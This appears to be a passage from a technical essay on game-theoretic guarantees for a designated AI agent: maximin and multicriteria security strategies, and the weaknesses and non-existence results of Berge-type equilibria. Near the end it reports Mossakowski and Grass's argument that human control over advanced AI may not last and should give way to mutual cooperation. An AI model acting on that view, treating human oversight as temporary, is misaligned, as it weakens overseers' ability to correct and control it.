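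min Σₖ αₖ u₁ᵏ(x₁, y), with a single minimum over y.

The second quantity is never lower than the first, because an opponent that must use the same y on every criterion has fewer options. When the weights are equal and the opponent can choose a different y for each criterion, the best strategy in Ghose and Prasad's game is to play Top with probability 2/3, which is back inside the interval.

A strategy that maximises a weighted sum of the floors with positive weights is Pareto-maximal, because any strategy with floors at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere would have a larger sum. Conversely, each floor is the smallest of finitely many linear functions of x₁, so the achievable floor vectors, together with all lower ones, form a convex region with flat faces. Every Pareto-maximal point of such a region maximises a weighted sum with positive weights.

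*On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games* (Puerto and Perea, 2014) covers both kinds of attack. Shapley's theorem, which concerns the common attack, connects the multicriteria solutions to the values of ordinary games whose payoffs are weighted sums of the criteria. Ghose (1991) characterised security strategies in terms of separate attacks. *Pareto-optimal security strategies as minimax strategies of a standard matrix game* (Voorneveld, 1999) then showed how to write the separate attacks as a single ordinary game in which each column lists one opposing action for each criterion.

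With five criteria and ten combinations of the others' actions, such a table has 10⁵ columns. A programme that Puerto and Perea take from Fernández and Puerto avoids this. It gives each criterion k its own variable vₖ and requires Σᵢ p(i) u₁ᵏ(i, c) ≥ vₖ for every k and c. For fixed weights, the developer maximises Σₖ αₖvₖ subject to 50 such constraints.

Puerto and Perea illustrate the difference with a game in which the agent has one action and two kinds of cost. The opponent can impose costs of (1, 0) or (0, 1). With a common attack, the opponent can mix these to produce any expected costs of the form (α, 1 − α). Separate attacks, one for each cost, give (1, 1), which no single strategy of the opponent can produce.

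Hamel and Löhne distrust the concept for this reason, writing that it leads to "very conservative strategies which make little sense in many cases". They are also dissatisfied with Shapley's equilibria, which give no worst-case estimate. They propose comparing strategies by the whole set of expected payoff vectors that the opponent can produce against each one. For an agent that maximises, a first strategy is better than a second if every vector the opponent can produce against the first is at least as good, on all criteria, as some vector it can produce against the second. In the first example, neither a nor b is better by this test. The others can hold b to (4, 4), which adds up to 8, while every vector under a adds up to 10, so b is not better than a. The vectors under a include (10, 0), which is worse than b on criterion 2, so a is not better than b either.

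The objection is a good one when good results on one criterion can make up for bad ones on another. Floors of (0, 0) are then a poor description of a, since the others have no single strategy that holds both expected payoffs to 0. A developer who has to answer for each criterion separately is in a different position, because "at least 4 on task success" and "at least 4 on harm avoided" are two promises, and each must hold against whichever attack would break it. Checking each promise against its own worst attack does not assume that anyone can carry out both attacks at once.

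It is also risky to settle a disagreement by mixing the two preferred strategies. Acosta-Ortega and Rafels give a game with three actions on each side, in which one strategy is best for criterion 1 and another for criterion 2, and both are Pareto-optimal security strategies. Mixing them in the ratio 3:2 gives floors of about 0.46 and 1.375, but another strategy has higher floors on both criteria, 0.47 and 1.42. Two teams that want different strategies would do better to negotiate over the floors and then solve for a strategy.

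### One defender and several opponents

Rass (2015), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)*, turns the separate attacks into separate players. His setting is the protection of infrastructure such as utility networks, where the defender knows what attackers can do but not what they want. A multi-goal security strategy comes with a list of assurances, one for each goal, and has to meet two conditions:

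- Against every strategy of the opponent, the payoff on each goal is at least its assurance, and for each goal some strategy of the opponent brings it down to exactly that level.
- If the defender plays anything else, the opponent has a strategy that holds at least one goal to its assurance or below.

The second condition is slightly weaker than Pareto-optimality, because it rules out only alternatives that raise every floor. An alternative could still raise some floors and leave the rest unchanged.

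To find such a strategy, Rass replaces the single opponent with d opponents, one for each of the defender's d goals. Each can take any action the original opponent could, and opponent i's payoff is the negative of the defender's payoff on goal i. The defender plays one strategy against all of them. Rass states that the defender's equilibrium strategies in this larger game are exactly the multi-goal security strategies. In an equilibrium here, no opponent can further lower the defender's payoff on its assigned goal, and the defender cannot improve on one goal without losing on another. In the first example, the opponent for goal 1 plays R and the opponent for goal 2 plays L, so the defender plays b, with an assurance of 4 on each goal.

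Such an equilibrium exists when the players choose their actions independently and the payoffs are ordinary expected values. If the choices depend on each other, Rass does not settle whether one always exists, because the payoffs may no longer be concave in the defender's strategy.

Rass (2018), in *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part Two)*, computes the strategies by fictitious play, a simulation in which every player keeps choosing the best reply to the frequencies of the others' past actions. Rass compares whole probability distributions of losses instead of expected values, and puts most emphasis on the largest possible loss. An option with a small typical loss can therefore rank below one with a large typical loss, if the first has a rare outcome worse than any of the second's. To avoid this, Rass cuts off a small fraction of the worst cases, say 5%, before comparing, so the guarantee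 no longer covers them. He also gives an example in which fictitious play fails to converge on such payoffs, and he approximates the tails of the distributions to address this.

### Scalarising before or after taking expectations

The linear programme for the worst criterion averages each criterion first and then takes the smallest margin. A developer could instead score each outcome by its worst criterion and then average the scores. Ropke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, call the first method scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but it does matter for most other scores.

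Suppose the agent has one action that always yields (10, 0), another that always yields (0, 10), and b, which always yields (4, 4). An even mix of the first two has expected payoffs of (5, 5), although no single outcome is (5, 5). If the developer takes expectations first, this mix scores 5 and beats b. If the developer scores each outcome first, the mix scores 0, since one criterion is 0 every time, and b is best. Kreines and colleagues point to this difficulty when they argue that averaging settles how to handle chance when there is one criterion, but not when there are several.

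Ropke and colleagues give a case in which averaging first is reasonable. An athlete wants both cardiovascular fitness and strength, and scores a training routine by multiplying the two. A run yields (4, 1) and a lifting session yields (1, 4), so each scores 4. Alternating between them averages (2.5, 2.5), which scores 6.25. The athlete cares about the routine over many weeks, so 6.25 is the relevant score. Averaging first is often unreasonable for harm, because a later harmless encounter may not repair the damage. If criterion 2 is harm avoided, the even mix in the previous example causes the worst possible harm in half of all encounters.

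For the worst-criterion score, scoring first is at least as strict as averaging first. The expected smallest margin cannot exceed the smallest expected margin, so a strategy that guarantees an expected smallest margin of v also guarantees an expected margin of at least v on every criterion. The converse fails, as the even mix shows. Scoring first is also easier to compute, because the developer can enter the smallest margin in each cell of the table and solve an ordinary zero-sum game, with one constraint for each combination of the others' actions.

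Taking expectations first can also remove equilibria. Ropke and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists if every agent's score is continuous and quasiconcave, meaning that the average of two payoff vectors never scores lower than the worse of the two. The smallest margin is quasiconcave, but its negative is not. In the data-store game, an intruder who wants to reduce the smaller survival probability scores 0 for the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), but −1/2 for their average. This is why the game had no saddle point until the opponent could also pick the criterion.

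### How weights and targets set the guarantee

In the data-store game, a small change in the weights can reverse the best strategy. With separate attacks and weight α on store 1, the agent maximises αp + (1 − α)(1 − p). If α is 0.51, the agent does best by always guarding store 1, which gives floors of 1 and 0. If α is 0.49, it does best by always guarding store 2, and the floors are 0 and 1. The developer can get floors between these extremes only when α is exactly 0.5, and then every strategy ties. So positive weights identify every Pareto-optimal security strategy, but they may identify some only as tied with others.

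A common attack produces a smoother result here. The intruder can hit only one store, and the maximin strategy for the weighted sum guards store 1 with probability equal to that store's weight. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 therefore give floors of 0.51 and 0.49. But the same method gave up payoff on both criteria in Ghose and Prasad's game, so a developer cannot rely on it to choose an efficient set of floors.

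Targets give more direct control. Hamel and Löhne credit a similar earlier proposal to Cook, who minimised the weighted amount by which a player falls short of its goals. Suppose the developer wants store 1 to survive with probability at least 0.8 and store 2 with probability at least 0.1. The worst-criterion programme sets the margins p − 0.8 and (1 − p) − 0.1 equal, which gives p = 0.85 and a surplus of 0.05 on each. With targets of 0.7 and 0.5, it gives p = 0.6 and v = −0.1. Both floors are then 0.1 below target, so no strategy can guarantee both.

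These margins are comparable because both criteria are probabilities. If one criterion is money and the other is time, which margin is smallest depends on the units. Restating a shortfall of 2 dollars as 200 cents makes the number a hundred times larger, and the programme may then use much more time to reduce it. The developer can avoid this by choosing an amount of money and an amount of time that would be equally serious to lose, and dividing each margin by the corresponding amount. Choosing those amounts is a value judgment, much as choosing weights is.

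Maximising the worst-criterion score can also miss available payoff on the other criteria. If one criterion has the same low margin whatever the agent does, every strategy may tie, and the programme may return one that does badly on all the others. A second linear programme fixes this by maximising the sum of the floors while keeping every margin at or above the v already found, which leads to a Pareto-optimal security strategy.

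## What Berge–Pareto equilibrium promises the designated agent

A maximin strategy protects the designated agent through its own choice alone. In a Berge equilibrium, the other agents do the most they can for the designated agent, and it does the same for each of them. A Berge–Pareto equilibrium is a Berge equilibrium that is also Pareto-maximal, meaning that no alternative is at least as good for every agent and better for one. It can give the designated agent a payoff far above the maximin value, but only while the others keep helping, and the definition does not prevent them from stopping.

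### From Berge's book to a definition

Larbani and Zhukovskii (2017), in *Berge Equilibrium in Normal Form Static Games*, trace Berge equilibrium to a definition in Claude Berge's 1957 book on games with many players. The definition uses two groups of players, P and K. A strategy profile is an equilibrium of P with respect to K when the members of K do their best to maximise the payoffs of the members of P.

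Few economists took up the book. In *How to play the games?*, Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2011) suggest this was partly because it was in French and had no economic examples, a lack that the economist Martin Shubik criticised in a review. A Russian translation appeared in 1961. In 1985, the Russian mathematician Vladislav Zhukovskii (also spelled Zhukovskiy) took the case in which P is a single player and K is everyone else, and required the condition to hold for every player at once. He was working on differential games, in which players act continuously over time, and wanted a concept for games with no Nash equilibrium. His student Konstantin Vaisman studied the concept in depth in 1994 and 1995 and found a serious weakness in it. In a later book, Mindia Salukvadze and Zhukovskii presented Berge equilibrium as a mathematical model of the Golden Rule.

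A profile x∗ is a Berge equilibrium if

uᵢ(xᵢ∗, x₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x∗) for every agent i and every x₋ᵢ.

If agent i keeps to its part of x∗, the others cannot raise its payoff, even by changing their strategies together. Some games have no such profile. *Berge equilibria in n-person 2-strategy games* (2019) mentions a three-person game that has none, even in mixed strategies.

Other games have many, and some of these are worse for everyone than others. In an example that Larbani and Zhukovskii give, two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1, and their payoffs are

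u₁ = 2x₁x₂ − x₂² and u₂ = 2x₁x₂ − x₁².

Each agent helps the other most by choosing the same number as the other. So every profile in which both choose the same number b is a Berge equilibrium, and it gives each agent a payoff of b². The Pareto requirement removes the equilibria with lower payoffs, such as the one in which both choose 0 and get nothing. It leaves only the two in which both choose 1 or both choose −1, where each agent gets 1.

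Some texts define Pareto-maximality relative to all profiles, and others only relative to Berge equilibria. The choice matters in the following game, in which each agent can keep a resource or give it away, and giving it away lowers the giver's payoff by more than it raises the receiver's.

| | Other keeps | Other gives |
|---|---|---|
| Designated agent keeps | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| Designated agent gives | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

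Giving always raises the other agent's payoff, so the only Berge equilibrium is for both agents to give, which leaves each with a payoff of 1. Each would get 3 if both kept what they had. Mutual giving is therefore a Berge–Pareto equilibrium if the definition only requires that no other Berge equilibrium Pareto-dominates it, since there are no others, but not if it requires that no profile at all does.

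Larbani and Zhukovskii define Pareto-maximality only among Berge equilibria. However, their method for finding such an equilibrium compares total payoffs across all profiles, so any profile it finds also meets the stricter requirement of being Pareto-maximal among all profiles. Neither requirement limits the harm the others can do by deviating from the equilibrium, because Pareto-maximality only compares profiles with one another.

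### An inequality that points the other way

For the designated agent, the floor condition and the Berge condition differ by one sign:

- Floor condition: u₁(x₁∗, x₋₁) ≥ u₁(x∗) for every x₋₁.
- Berge condition: u₁(x₁∗, x₋₁) ≤ u₁(x∗) for every x₋₁.

The floor condition makes the payoff at x∗ the lowest that the agent can get while it plays x₁∗, whereas the Berge condition makes it the highest. The Berge condition does not limit how far the payoff can fall if the others deviate. In the earlier example, where the agent leaves copies of a file with two others, the profile in which both keep their copies meets the Berge condition for that agent because its payoff of 5 is the highest possible, but the others can still reduce it to 0.

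A profile can meet both conditions for the designated agent, but only if the agent's payoff from playing x₁∗ is the same whatever the others do. Together, the conditions require u₁(x₁∗, x₋₁) to be both at least and at most u₁(x∗) for every x₋₁, so the two payoffs must be equal.

This happens, for example, with the maximin strategy in Harsanyi's game and with working alone in the delegation example. In both cases the agent's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do, and its developer can confirm this from u₁ without equilibrium analysis. In every other case, the payoff at a Berge equilibrium is strictly above the floor of the agent's strategy, so a developer who treats it as a guaranteed payoff will overstate the guarantee.

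Under the Berge condition, the designated agent's payoff falls or stays the same when the others deviate, which deters only agents that care about that payoff. The condition is easy to mistake for protection because it resembles the Nash condition, which also has a "≤". In the Nash condition, however, the payoff that would fall or stay the same belongs to the agent that deviates, so a self-interested agent has a reason to stay. Courtois and colleagues write that Berge equilibrium is not immune to unilateral deviations and does not establish whether a player could do better by leaving.

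Other descriptions of the equilibrium are less accurate. Larbani and Zhukovskii credit Vaisman with showing that it is "immune" to deviations by coalitions, which is true only in the sense that a coalition of all the others cannot improve the remaining agent's payoff. *Causal Mirage Equilibrium in Agentic Machine Intelligence* (Tembine, 2025) gives the inequality correctly and notes that deviations can lower the agent's payoff, but then says the others' strategies "mutually support and protect" the agent. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) states that an agent's opponents "cannot, in equilibrium, push the outcome below her current payoff". Under the paper's own definition, the opponents maximise her payoff, so they cannot push it *above* that level. Some guarantees do hold when a limited number of agents deviate, but they use the opposite inequality, which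 sets a floor on the agent's payoff.

Choosing a better Berge equilibrium can weaken the guarantee. In the game with numbers between −1 and 1, choosing 0 guarantees the agent at least −1, which is the maximin value. Choosing 1 guarantees only −3, because the other agent could choose −1. The Pareto requirement therefore raises the agent's equilibrium payoff from 0 to 1 but lowers its guaranteed payoff from −1 to −3.

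The designated agent can do badly even when the other agent is not hostile. The game has two Berge–Pareto equilibria, one at 1 and one at −1, with the same payoffs. If two well-meaning developers pick different ones, both agents get −3, the worst payoff in the game. So the equilibrium selection problem remains even among agents that want to help each other.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The best-known argument for Berge equilibrium comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

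| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Designated agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Designated agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1. Mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium, because if either agent defected, the other's payoff would fall from 3 to 0. No other profile is a Berge equilibrium, because cooperating always gives the other agent more than defecting does. Mutual cooperation also has the highest total payoff in the table, so it is Pareto-maximal among all profiles. It is therefore the Berge–Pareto equilibrium in either sense, and it gives the designated agent three times its payoff at the Nash equilibrium.

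In this equilibrium, the designated agent cooperates, which guarantees it a payoff of only 0. Defecting guarantees 1, the maximin value. A developer who builds the agent to cooperate because the equilibrium payoff is 3 gives up that guaranteed 1, and the agent could get 0.

Larbani and Zhukovskii acknowledge this risk. In their version, two firms sell the same product and choose between a regular price and a price cut. If both keep the regular price, each gets 20, and if both cut, each gets 10. If one firm keeps the regular price out of altruism and the other cuts, the altruistic firm gets 5, the lowest payoff in the game, and its rival gets 25, the highest.

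The same reasoning gives a better result in the doorway game. Yielding always helps the other robot, so the only Berge equilibrium is for both to yield, which gives each a payoff of 3. Yielding is also the maximin strategy, so an agent that follows the Berge strategy keeps its full guarantee. If two companies both follow it, their robots will never collide. A developer can tell the two situations apart by computing the floor of x₁∗, which can't be inferred from the equilibrium payoff.

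### Vaisman's counterexample

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent falls below its maximin value only when the other agent deviates. Vaisman found that it can also happen when everyone plays the equilibrium. In his game, the designated agent chooses any real number x₁, the other agent chooses x₂ between −1 and 1, and the payoffs are

u₁ = −4x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂² and u₂ = 5 − (x₁ − 1)².

(Larbani and Zhukovskii print the first coefficient as −2, but the values they derive require −4.)

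The other agent's payoff depends only on x₁ and is highest at x₁ = 1, so the Berge condition for that agent requires the designated agent to choose x₁ = 1. The designated agent's payoff is then −4 + 2x₂ + x₂², which is highest at x₂ = 1. The only Berge equilibrium is therefore (1, 1), where the designated agent gets −1. But if it chose x₁ = 0 instead, it would get x₂², which is never negative. Its maximin value is 0, so the equilibrium gives it less than it could have secured alone.

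A Nash equilibrium never gives an agent less than its maximin value, but a Berge equilibrium can, even with the Pareto requirement added. The other agent gets 5 only if x₁ = 1, and the designated agent then gets at most −1, so (1, 1) is Pareto-maximal even among all profiles. The designated agent sacrifices its own payoff to serve the other agent, which cannot make up the loss.

The result is especially perverse against an adversary. Suppose the designated agent can lock a data store or leave it unlocked, and the other agent can attack or hold back. The game is zero-sum, so the table shows only the designated agent's payoffs:

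| | Other attacks | Other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Designated agent locks | 0 | 0 |
| Designated agent leaves it unlocked | −5 | −1 |

Locking the store guarantees the designated agent a payoff of 0. But leaving it unlocked is always better for the adversary, so the Berge condition requires the designated agent to leave it unlocked and the adversary to hold back in return. This is the only Berge equilibrium, and it is Pareto-maximal, as every profile of a zero-sum game is. In this equilibrium the designated agent gets −1, and an adversary that does not hold back can reduce that to −5.

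### What Vaisman's requirement adds

Vaisman's solution was to add a requirement to the definition. If vᵢ is agent i's maximin value, the profile must also satisfy

vᵢ ≤ uᵢ(x∗) for every agent i.

A Berge equilibrium that meets this requirement is called a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium. The requirement excludes the equilibria in Vaisman's game, the unlocked data store and the exchange of gifts. In the exchange of gifts, each agent gets only 1 but could have secured 3 by keeping its resource.

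Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011), in *Mutual support in games*, give a simple test for it. Let w₁ be the highest payoff that the others could secure *for* the designated agent, whatever it did:

w₁ = max over x₋₁ of min over x₁ of u₁(x₁, x₋₁).

Every Berge equilibrium gives the agent at least w₁. The others have a strategy that gives it at least w₁ whatever it plays, including x₁∗, and at a Berge equilibrium their strategies give it at least as much. So if w₁ is at least v₁, and the same holds for every other agent, any Berge equilibrium meets Vaisman's requirement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, w₁ is 3, because an agent whose partner cooperates gets 3 or 5. In the gift game, w₁ is 1 and v₁ is 3, so this condition fails.

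The other agents can guarantee the designated agent w₁ if they choose to, whereas the agent can guarantee itself v₁ without their help.

Vaisman's requirement doesn't change who is in control, because it applies only to the payoff at x∗, when all the others are playing their parts. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it, since 3 is more than 1, and the cooperating agent still gets 0 if the other defects. To protect the agent against deviations, the requirement would have to be

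v₁ ≤ u₁(x₁∗, x₋₁) for every x₋₁.

This means the floor of x₁∗ is at least v₁, so x₁∗ must be a maximin strategy. Yielding is a maximin strategy in the doorway game. A developer who wants this protection can solve for a maximin strategy directly, then look for a good profile that includes it.

A selfish player can gain by defecting unilaterally from a Berge–Vaisman equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting raises its payoff from 3 to 5 and leaves the cooperating agent with 0. Colman and colleagues mistakenly write that a selfish player cannot gain this way, and conclude that such an equilibrium can arise even if everyone knows that one player is selfish. A developer whose agent has to work beside one self-interested stranger cannot rely on that claim.

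### The case for mutual support

Defenders of Berge equilibrium mostly do not offer it as a worst-case guarantee. Colman and colleagues use it to model people who want to help each other. They describe a married couple, one a jazz lover and the other a classical music lover, who each choose a recording as an anniversary present for the other. One would expect each to choose the other's favourite music, even though they will both have to listen to it. A theory in which each maximises only their own enjoyment misses the reason for these choices.

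Larbani and Zhukovskii connect the concept with the Golden Rule, the principle that one should treat others as one would like to be treated. They point out that when the others maximise one player's payoff, only half of the rule is satisfied, because the player must also do the same for them. The designated agent does its half by playing x₁∗, but its own payoff depends on the others doing theirs.

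There is good evidence that people often cooperate when a purely selfish player would not. Courtois and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which about 50% of subjects cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the public-goods experiments they discuss, between 50% and 65% of subjects contributed on condition that others did too, and less than 30% were pure free riders. Colman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants knew that their partner had already defected. When the experimenters led them to feel empathy for the partner, who had recently gone through a painful break-up, 45% still cooperated, compared with none in the control condition.

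These figures support Berge equilibrium more strongly as a description of some human behaviour than as advice. If half the population cooperates, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above averages 1.5 by cooperating, which is better than its maximin value of 1, but it averages 3 by defecting. Many contributors in the public-goods experiments were also conditional cooperators, so they may not help a stranger that cannot convince them it will reciprocate.

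Courtois and colleagues treat the Berge rule as a complement to the Nash rule. They expect people to switch between the two, caring about others' welfare in some situations if they believe the others will reciprocate. They hold that nobody should use the Berge rule against an opponent in a zero-sum game, so the unlocked data store is not an objection to their view. But the developer then has to know which situation the agent is in, and an agent among unknown others may not be able to tell.

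The Stag Hunt is a better case for mutual support than the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone. Colman and colleagues rank the outcomes for each hunter as 4 for a joint stag hunt, 3 for catching a hare while the other tries for the stag, 2 if both hunt hares, and 1 for trying for the stag alone. Hunting the stag together and both hunting hares are Nash equilibria, but only the joint stag hunt is a Berge equilibrium. Berge equilibrium therefore helps to select between the two Nash equilibria, and a player who expects the other to hunt the stag has no selfish reason to hunt a hare instead.

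Even if every agent followed the Berge rule, it would not always help the person who sets the rules of a shared system. Savva and colleagues consider a planner who does not know the agents' preferences and wants a mechanism whose Berge equilibria produce exactly the outcomes the planner considers best for any preferences the agents might have. If the agents may have any strict ranking of the outcomes, and the planner never wants an outcome when all of them prefer some other one, then the planner can only use a mechanism that always gives one fixed agent its favourite outcome. With self-interested agents and Nash equilibrium, this restriction arises only when there are two agents.

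That result concerns the design of institutions and does not show that mutual support fails in any particular game. It also assumes that every ranking is possible, so it may not apply to a platform whose agents are known to share some interests. But when nothing is known about the agents' aims, the platform is close to the case that the theorem covers, and the designated agent has no assurance that its wishes would be the ones that count.

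### What the developer must know about the others

Some researchers have proposed Berge equilibrium for relations between people and AI. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, argue that human control over advanced AI may not last and that the two sides should aim for stable cooperation, for which Berge equilibrium is one of their models. They name three conditions:

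- Transparency: each side knows what the other wants well enough to promote it.
- Mutual modelling: each side believes that the other is also trying to promote its interests.
- Trust: each side can detect defection, and defection damages the defector's reputation.

They say that current AI development meets none of the three conditions. Even developers do not know their systems' utility functions, and AI systems have no reason to think that people are maximising AI welfare and no means of dealing with people who defect. Mossakowski and Grass regard a preference for following one's own moral norms as a more robust basis for cooperation.

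Transparency is a demanding condition for the designated agent too. Its strategy in a Berge equilibrium has to be good for the others, so its developer needs their payoff functions to compute it, whereas a maximin strategy requires only u₁. An adversary that misstates its aims could therefore influence what the designated agent does for it. The others also have to know the designated agent's aims, be willing to promote them, and choose the same equilibrium if there are several.

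A developer who has some evidence about the others can work out how much confidence the Berge strategy needs. Suppose they all play their parts with probability q, and otherwise do the worst they can. The agent's expected payoff from x₁∗ is then at least its maximin value v₁ if

q ≥ (v₁ − floor(x₁∗)) / (u₁(x∗) − floor(x₁∗)).

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives (1 − 0)/(3 − 0), or 1/3. In the Stag Hunt, with the rankings treated as payoffs, it gives (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), also 1/3. In the doorway game it gives 0, since yielding is a maximin strategy.

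Matching the maximin value is a weak guarantee, because the agent might do better with another strategy against the same others. In the Stag Hunt, if the other agent hunts the stag with probability q, hunting the stag gives an average payoff of 1 + 3q and hunting a hare gives 2 + q, so the stag is better when q exceeds 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating gives 3q and defecting gives 1 + 4q, so defecting is better at every q. Cooperating there is in the designated agent's own interest only if the other agent's choice depends on what the designated agent does, and the developer must have good reason to believe that it does.

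## Whether Berge–Pareto equilibria exist

A developer can only build an agent to play its part of a Berge–Pareto equilibrium if the game has one. Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. The same is not true of Berge equilibrium, although Zhukovskiy and various co-authors have claimed equally general results. Every finite game with two agents has a Berge equilibrium, but some games with three agents do not, even when each agent has only two actions.

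### Zhukovskiy's saddle-point test

The method turns the search for an equilibrium into a zero-sum game between two imaginary players, each of whom chooses a whole profile. A proposer puts forward a profile z as the equilibrium, and a challenger looks for a profile x that reveals a fault in it. For each agent i, let

φᵢ(x, z) = uᵢ(zᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(z).

This is what agent i gains if it keeps to its part of z while all the others switch to their parts of x. Let the gain in total payoff be

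φ₀(x, z) = Σⱼ uⱼ(x) − Σⱼ uⱼ(z).

The challenger's payoff ψ(x, z) is the largest of all these gains, which makes it a Germeier convolution. The challenger tries to maximize this payoff, while the proposer tries to minimize it.

Suppose ψ has a saddle point (x⁰, z∗) in pure profiles, so that

ψ(x, z∗) ≤ ψ(x⁰, z∗) ≤ ψ(x⁰, z) for every x and every z.

Then z∗ is a Berge–Pareto equilibrium. Setting z = x⁰ in the right-hand inequality gives ψ(x⁰, z∗) ≤ ψ(x⁰, x⁰) = 0, because switching from a profile to itself changes nobody's payoff. The left-hand inequality then gives ψ(x, z∗) ≤ 0 for every x. Since ψ is the largest of the gains, none of them is positive. The other agents therefore cannot raise any agent's payoff by changing their strategies, which is the Berge condition. No profile has a higher total payoff either, so none can be at least as good for every agent and better for one.

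In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with C for cooperating, D for defecting and the designated agent's action first, ψ takes these values:

| Challenge x | z = CC | z = CD | z = DC | z = DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| CD | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| DC | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| DD | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, if the proposer chooses DD and the challenger chooses CC, ψ is 4, because an agent that keeps defecting would see its payoff rise from 1 to 5 if the other cooperated. Only the CC column has no positive entry. The top entry in that column is a saddle point because it is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column. The test therefore correctly identifies mutual cooperation.

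Conversely, if z∗ is a Berge equilibrium and no profile has a higher total payoff, then (z∗, z∗) is a saddle point, because ψ(x, z∗) is never positive and ψ(z∗, z) is at least the gain in total payoff from z to z∗, which is never negative. The test therefore finds exactly those Berge equilibria that have the highest total payoff of all profiles. In Vaisman's game, the only Berge equilibrium is Pareto-maximal among all profiles, but its total payoff is 4, while the profile with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 has a total of 5. So ψ has no pure saddle point in that game.

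### The claim for mixed strategies

Many games have no Berge equilibrium in pure strategies, so a natural step is to let the agents use mixed strategies, as Nash did. *Existence of Berge equilibrium in mixed strategies* (Zhukovskiy, Sachkov and Smirnova, 2014) gives existence conditions for a related solution in games with uncertain factors. *Existence of Berge equilibrium in conflicts under uncertainty* (Zhukovskiy, Chikrii and Soldatova, 2016) claims that Berge equilibria exist in mixed strategies and reduces finding one to finding a saddle point of a Germeier convolution.

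*The existence of Berge equilibrium* (Makarkina, Zhukovskii and Bel'skikh, 2018) states that the claim requires only that the agents' strategy sets be compact, which for sets of numbers or vectors means closed and bounded, and that the payoff functions be continuous. Nearly every game in applied work meets both conditions. *Synthesis of equilibrium* (Zhukovskiy, Zhukovskaya and Smirnova, 2023) also assumes that the strategy sets are convex and makes a much stronger claim, that some mixed profile is at once a Nash equilibrium, a Berge equilibrium and Pareto-maximal.

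Some earlier existence theorems for Berge equilibrium, published by Abalo and Kostreva in 2004 and 2005, were incorrect. *A note on Berge equilibrium* presents a game that meets their assumptions but has no Berge equilibrium. The note adds a condition that corrects the theorems and raises the same objection to an earlier theorem by Radjef.

### A three-agent game with no Berge equilibrium

Larbani and Zhukovskii's 2017 survey listed as an open problem whether every finite game with more than two players has a Berge equilibrium. Pykacz, Bytner and Frackiewicz (2018) showed that some do not in *Example of a finite game with no Berge equilibria at all*, using a game that Bytner had found for his master's thesis.

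Three agents have two actions each. Let p, q and r be the probabilities with which agents 1, 2 and 3 choose their first action. Their expected payoffs are

u₁ = q + r, u₂ = 1 + p − r, u₃ = 2 − p − q.

No agent can affect its own payoff. The last column of the table shows how much each agent could still gain if the other two chose the actions best for it.

| Actions of agents 1, 2, 3 | Payoffs | Largest possible gains |
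|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 2 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 0 |

A Berge equilibrium would need all zeros in the last column, and no row has them. There is no Berge equilibrium in mixed strategies either. Whatever an agent does, the other two could give it a payoff of 2, so its possible gain is 2 − uᵢ. The three payoffs always add up to 3, so the three possible gains also add up to 3, and at least one of them is 1 or more. Pykacz and colleagues prove the same result geometrically. For each agent, the profiles in which the others maximize its payoff form one edge of a cube with coordinates p, q and r, and no point lies on all three edges.

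With two agents, each has only one other agent to help, but here each has two, and they want opposite things from it. Agent 1's first action helps agent 2 and hurts agent 3, agent 2's helps agent 1 and hurts agent 3, and agent 3's helps agent 1 and hurts agent 2. Nash equilibrium and Pareto-maximality don't help choose a profile either. Every profile is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can change its own payoff, and every profile is Pareto-maximal because the total payoff is constant.

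Pykacz and colleagues take the 2014 theorem to rest on additional constraints and say only that it does not extend to finite games, so they do not present the game as a refutation. The 2023 theorem requires convex strategy sets, and a list of two actions is not convex, but the game is easy to restate so that it meets the conditions. Let each agent's pure strategy be a number between 0 and 1 (p, q or r), and keep the same payoff formulas. The strategy sets are now convex and compact, and the payoffs are continuous. Mixing over these numbers only replaces each with its average, because the payoffs are linear in each of them, so there is still no Berge equilibrium.

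### The step that fails

The 2023 proof lets the challenger and the proposer use mixed strategies. If the challenger draws x from a distribution μ and the proposer independently draws z from a distribution ν, the challenger's payoff ψ(μ, ν) is the average of ψ(x, z) over the two draws. Since ψ is continuous, Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem gives this game a saddle point (μ⁰, ν∗). Zhukovskiy and colleagues then reuse the argument for pure profiles, setting ν = μ⁰ and writing ψ(μ⁰, μ⁰) = 0.

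That equation is the mistake. Although ψ(x, x) is 0 for any single profile x, two independent draws from the same distribution are usually different profiles, and the largest gain from one to the other is often positive.

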